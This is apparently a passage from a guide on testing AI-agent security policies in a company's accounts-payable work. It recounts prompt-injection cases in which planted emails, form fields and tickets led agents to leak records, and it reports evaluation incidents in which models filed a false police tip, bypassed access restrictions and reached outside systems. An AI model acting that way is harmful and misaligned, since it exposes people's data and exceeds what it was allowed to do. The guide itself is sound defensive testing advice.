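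| OpenAI workspace agents | Not applicable | Connector events, usually within 30 minutes | Trigger and connector events, usually within 30 minutes |
| Google Workspace Studio | Not applicable | Rarely applicable, because flows normally start from a trigger | The flow and its owner |

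## Testing whether the policy works in each kind of run

An administrator can read a policy's scope from its settings, but only a test shows whether the policy stops anything in a particular run. Documented failures, most of them demonstrations by security researchers, are a good guide to what the accounts-payable department should test. Anthropic's 2026 reports describe actions on real websites and systems, but these happened during evaluations and internal use, not in customers' deployments.

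### An email that started a customer service agent

In 2025 the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had promoted as a showcase. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes how the replica started whenever anyone sent an email to its inbox. Zenity's researchers emailed it instructions and first got it to reveal the names of its files and tools. They then used those names to make it email them a whole file of account owners, followed by dozens of customer records from Salesforce, a customer database. The replies came within seconds, and no employee took part.

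The agent accepted email from any sender, and nothing stopped it from sending customer records to whoever asked for them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and closed the case on April 24, 2025, 62 days after Zenity reported it. Based on its own tests, Zenity thinks the fix mainly filters malicious messages before they reach the agent. The original attack wording no longer works, but Zenity expects other wordings to get through.

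Security vendors have an interest in alarming results. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports but treats this one as serious because Microsoft did. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, an entry in a database of AI risks, lists the case as an exercise, so the case shows what was possible but isn't evidence that customer data was stolen.

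The accounts-payable department should run its own email test twice, once from an unknown address and once from an address on the supplier list. If a sender filter stops the first email, only the second can show whether the later checks work.

### A form field and a patch that may not have held

The second failure in Copilot Studio is listed in the public catalog of security flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) describes it as letting an attacker without a login view sensitive information. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 7.5 out of 10, or high.

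Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* describes an attack in which text in one field of a SharePoint form overrode an agent's instructions, and the agent then used its email tool to send data out. The safeguards detected the problem but did not block it. A test that records only whether a policy matched would have counted this as a success, so the department needs to record separately whether the email was sent.

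According to Claw Times (2026), a news site, Capsule Security reported the flaw to Microsoft on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. Capsule later said the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. A customer can see what its own agent does by putting a harmless request in its own form, without having to decide which company to believe.

Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's agents. Salesforce responded by requiring, by default, that a person confirm agents' email actions, which helps only if someone answers the request.

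### A ServiceNow agent that recruited another agent

Security company AppOmni found a failure in ServiceNow's Now Assist that had features of both interactive and automatically triggered runs, because a person started the agent but the tools then acted without supervision.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a user who could file support tickets but not read other people's. As that user, Costello filed a ticket with instructions in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the ticket. The agent had no tool for what the instructions required, so it called a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. Both agents worked with the administrator's access rights. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator role and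 to email record contents outside the company.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout and did not stop this. Three defaults made it possible:

- The available models supported *agent discovery*, which lets one agent find and use another.
- ServiceNow put agents published to the same channel on one team.
- It also made each published agent discoverable to its teammates.

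The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November and quoted Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation, so customers have to make the fix themselves. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, and separate teams for agents with different duties. It also advises administrators to leave one system property off, because when it is on, a single unsupervised tool makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, but these fixes don't require it.

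An agent's test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the agent. If the accounts-payable agent passes a test on Monday and a colleague publishes a record-editing agent to the same channel on Tuesday, the first agent can do more than it could during the test. The result can also depend on who starts the run, so a test with a clerk's login doesn't show what would happen with an administrator's.

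### When a person's question or click sets off the leak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the closest comparison from chat. The attacker emails an employee, but the attack takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email as background. Willison (2025) explains that in attacks of this type, the planted instructions make the assistant look up private data and put it in the address of a link, which carries the data to the attacker's server. The attack got past Copilot's filters for planted instructions. The research group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 11.

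In Zenity's demonstration, the attacker chose when the run started. In EchoLeak, an employee unknowingly triggered the attack by asking the assistant an ordinary question, so the employee's presence gave little protection. Tests of chat should therefore include attacks placed in documents the assistant retrieves, as well as in typed messages.

The person's role differs greatly between two other demonstrations. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose emails, meeting details and login codes after a single click. In Tenable's demonstration (2025), the attacker was the person chatting with a Copilot Studio agent, and got it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. For interactive agents, the department should also test requests that a dishonest clerk might make.

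### A false police tip and other late discoveries

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and nobody had asked it to send the police a tip.

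The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, so the safeguard that limited the harm was the recipient's.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article on a machine-written news site, reports that the police statement also gives a date of September 28. This fits Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If Anthropic discovered it on September 28, the tip had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and the police heard about the discovery nine days later.

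Besides the tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company is changing its training to make such behavior less likely and has cut live web access for internal evaluations.

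These cases show that an AI developer with full access to its own records can take months to find an action that no person was watching. They don't show how often customers' agents do such things. The accounts-payable agent would process 2,880 invoices in 72 nights.

Searching the records later can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation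 group.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. A company can test its own search in a similar way by planting a marked run in its records and checking whether the search finds it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software the company added to detect, during a run, when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the tool call before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person.

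### One harmless violation on four paths

The basic test puts the same harmless violation into each kind of run and follows what happens. For the ban on emailing strangers, the accounts-payable department could do this:

1. Create a made-up supplier, Heron Test Ltd., that the company can't pay, and an outside mailbox that the company controls.
2. Write a request to email Heron's record to that mailbox. Give each path its own code, from HERON-1 to HERON-4, so that the tester can match every log entry and email to a path.
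3. Write down what should happen on each path under the current policies.
4. Tell one person in the security team, who can call off an alarm. If everyone knows about the test, it can't show whether anyone would notice.
5. Place the request in a chat message, a message to the agent, the shared list of jobs that the agent reads at 2:00, and an email to the invoice mailbox.
6. For each path, record whether a policy matched, whether the email arrived, when a log entry became readable, and when somebody who didn't know about the test reported it.
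7. Remove the leftovers, above all the line on the shared list, which the agent might otherwise read again the next night.

The department should do this with the live agent, because a copy in a test environment may have different policies. With the three policies from its inventory, the results might look like this:

| Path | Did a policy match? | Stopped? | First readable log entry | Noticed by a person |
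|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message, 10:00 | No | Nothing to stop, because the assistant has no email tool | 10:05 | No |
| Message to the agent, 10:00 | No | No, the email arrived at 10:01 | 10:05 | No |
| Shared list, read at 2:00 | Yes | Yes | 2:05 | 8:30, after 6½ hours |
| Email at 23:10 | Yes | Yes | 23:15 | 8:30, after 9 hours and 20 minutes |

The second row is a coverage gap because the ban covers only automatically triggered runs. The company may have left this gap on purpose so that clerks can write to new suppliers, and the list of expected results from step 3 will show whether it did. The chat result would change if the IT department gave the assistant an email tool.

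The log column should give the time an entry became readable, which can be half an hour later than the entry's timestamp. The tester should also read the rest of each blocked run, because a blocked agent might try to send Heron's record another way. Anthropic found that most of the unintended actions in its October report involved a model working around a restriction instead of stopping.

When no policy matches, the cause may be the scope or the check. The tester can tell which by adding a temporary policy with the same scope that flags only the word "HERON". If the temporary policy matches and the real one doesn't, the real check missed the violation. If neither matches, either the policies don't cover that kind of run or they don't examine the place where the text was. The tester should try the text in both an email body and an attached PDF, because a check may read only one of them.

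To test the prompt-injection policy in chat and interactive agents, the tester should put a harmless instruction in a file and ask an ordinary question about the file. If the tester typed the instruction directly, the policy would have no reason to match, because the instruction would come from the user and not from an outsider.

### What a clean result proves

A single trial on each path is enough to find a path that no policy covers, because every violation gets through there. Estimating how often a working check misses a violation takes many more trials.

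Suppose a check misses a share *p* of violations, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that still fits a clean result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a miss | The miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
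| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a check misses no violations in 300 trials, the exact 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 0.99%. A check that misses at least 1% of violations has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, so the tester should decide on the number of trials beforehand rather than continue until the result looks good.

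The limit on the miss rate applies to each path separately. If the department splits 300 trials evenly across four paths, each path gets 75, and finding no misses shows only that each path's miss rate is below 3.9%. Showing that each rate is below 1% takes 1,200 trials in total, again with no misses. The agent needs 100 minutes to process 300 emails at 20 seconds each, the speed assumed for invoices in the nightly run, so most of the work is in writing the emails. The trials can run on a copy of the agent if the four-path test has confirmed that the live agent has the same coverage.

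The trials should differ in wording, language, layout and file type, as real invoices do. Sending the same email 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent trials. If the check compares text with a fixed pattern, the result will be the same every time, so the tester learns no more than from sending it once.

Even 300 varied trials test the check only against the kinds of violation they include. If every trial is a request to email a record, the results don't show whether the check would stop a change to bank details. They also don't predict how often the check would stop an attacker, who can look for wordings that get past it. Zenity gave this warning about Microsoft's fix.

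Anthropic's large transcript search found all four known cases again, which was a useful check. By the same formula, though, four successes out of four are consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. Anthropic also knew about those cases when it designed the search.

The department should mix in harmless invoices, including awkward ones such as "please disregard our previous invoice", because a check that blocks everything would also catch all 300 violations.

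### Switching off the check, adding an agent and removing an owner

The four-path test assumes that the checking service works, the inventory lists the agent, and the agent's owner is still at the company. Three more tests cover cases where these assumptions are false.

**The checking service is down.** In a test environment, an administrator connects the agent first to a checking service that never answers and then to one that returns an error, since the product may treat the two differently. The tester repeats the violation once with a search and once with a write action. Some products fail open, meaning they allow an action when the check fails, so the email to the outside mailbox may arrive even though the policy is switched on and correctly scoped. If the company can't disconnect the service, it can put a deliberate typo in a rule for a test agent. The tester should also note whether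 anyone gets an alert about the outage and whether anyone later reviews the calls that went through unchecked.

**Somebody builds a new agent.** A tester builds a small agent with the default settings, as an ordinary employee would, without telling the people who manage the policies, and then gives it the marked request. In some products new agents don't inherit existing policies, so the new agent may fail where the established one passed. The tester should record how many days the agent takes to appear in the inventory with an owner's name. A duplicate of the accounts-payable agent is also worth testing, because it might have all of the original's tools but none of its policies. If the product has agent discovery, the older agents on the same team need retesting too.

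**The owner leaves.** IT creates an account for an invented employee, who builds an agent with a nightly schedule. The personnel and IT departments then process the employee's departure in the normal way, and the tester watches what the agent does:

- If it keeps running with the former employee's access, the company has an agent that nobody is responsible for.
- If it stops without an alert, nobody may notice until suppliers complain about late payment.
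- If it pauses and a named colleague has to take it over before it runs again, the process works.

This test should run for more than one night, because a stored login may keep working for some time after IT closes the account. The tester should also find out where the agent's approval requests and error messages go after the departure, since they could easily end up in a mailbox that no one opens.

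### Suspending a running agent and its triggers

If someone discovers that an automatically triggered agent is emailing supplier records to a stranger, the company has to stop the current run and prevent the next one. These may require separate controls, and the person on call may not have access to both.

To test the first, the department can have the agent add numbered rows to a test spreadsheet, one every few seconds, while the person on call tries to suspend it. The last row number shows how far the agent got after the order to stop. The department should measure the time from the alert rather than from the click to suspend, because finding the right page and password may take longer than the suspension itself. At the assumed speed of one write action every ten seconds, a five-minute delay means 30 more write actions. The department should run at least one of these tests at night, with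 the people and logins available at that hour.

The tester then tries to start the suspended agent in every way listed in the inventory. An email to the invoice mailbox, the 2:00 schedule, a clerk's message, a clerk's personal schedule, an automated flow and a request from another agent should all fail. Any that still starts the agent needs its own entry in the emergency instructions.

Tests should also cover turning the agent back on. Emails that arrived during the suspension may never start a run, which leaves invoices unprocessed, or they may all start runs at once, which is dangerous if one of them is the forged invoice that led to the suspension. Somebody should remove suspicious emails from the mailbox before reactivating the trigger.

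If the vendor's stop button fails, IT can revoke the login the agent uses for email and the supplier database. If that login is the manager's, the manager loses access too. The department should test revoking the login once in advance and note what else stops working.

### When to repeat the tests

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A policy's scope, condition or response | Four-path test for that policy |
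| The model, or the agent's instructions or tools | Four-path test, and the 300 varied trials for the most serious violations |
| The checking service, or its settings | Test with the service switched off, and the 300 varied trials |
| A new agent on the same team or channel | Four-path test for the new agent and for those that can call on it |
| The agent's owner or credentials | Four-path test, and a suspension |
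| A vendor's fix for a known flaw | A harmless version of the same situation, in the company's own agent |
| Nothing that the company knows of | Four-path test every month, and a suspension every three months |

The last row is there because vendors change their products without asking customers. With monthly testing, a coverage gap that opens just after a test can last 30 nights, during which the agent processes 1,200 invoices. Weekly testing reduces that to 280. Testing the schedule path takes only one line in a file, and testing the email path takes only one email, so the department can automate both tests and run them every week. A person should still compare the results with the expected ones, because an automated test that has stopped running also produces no failures.
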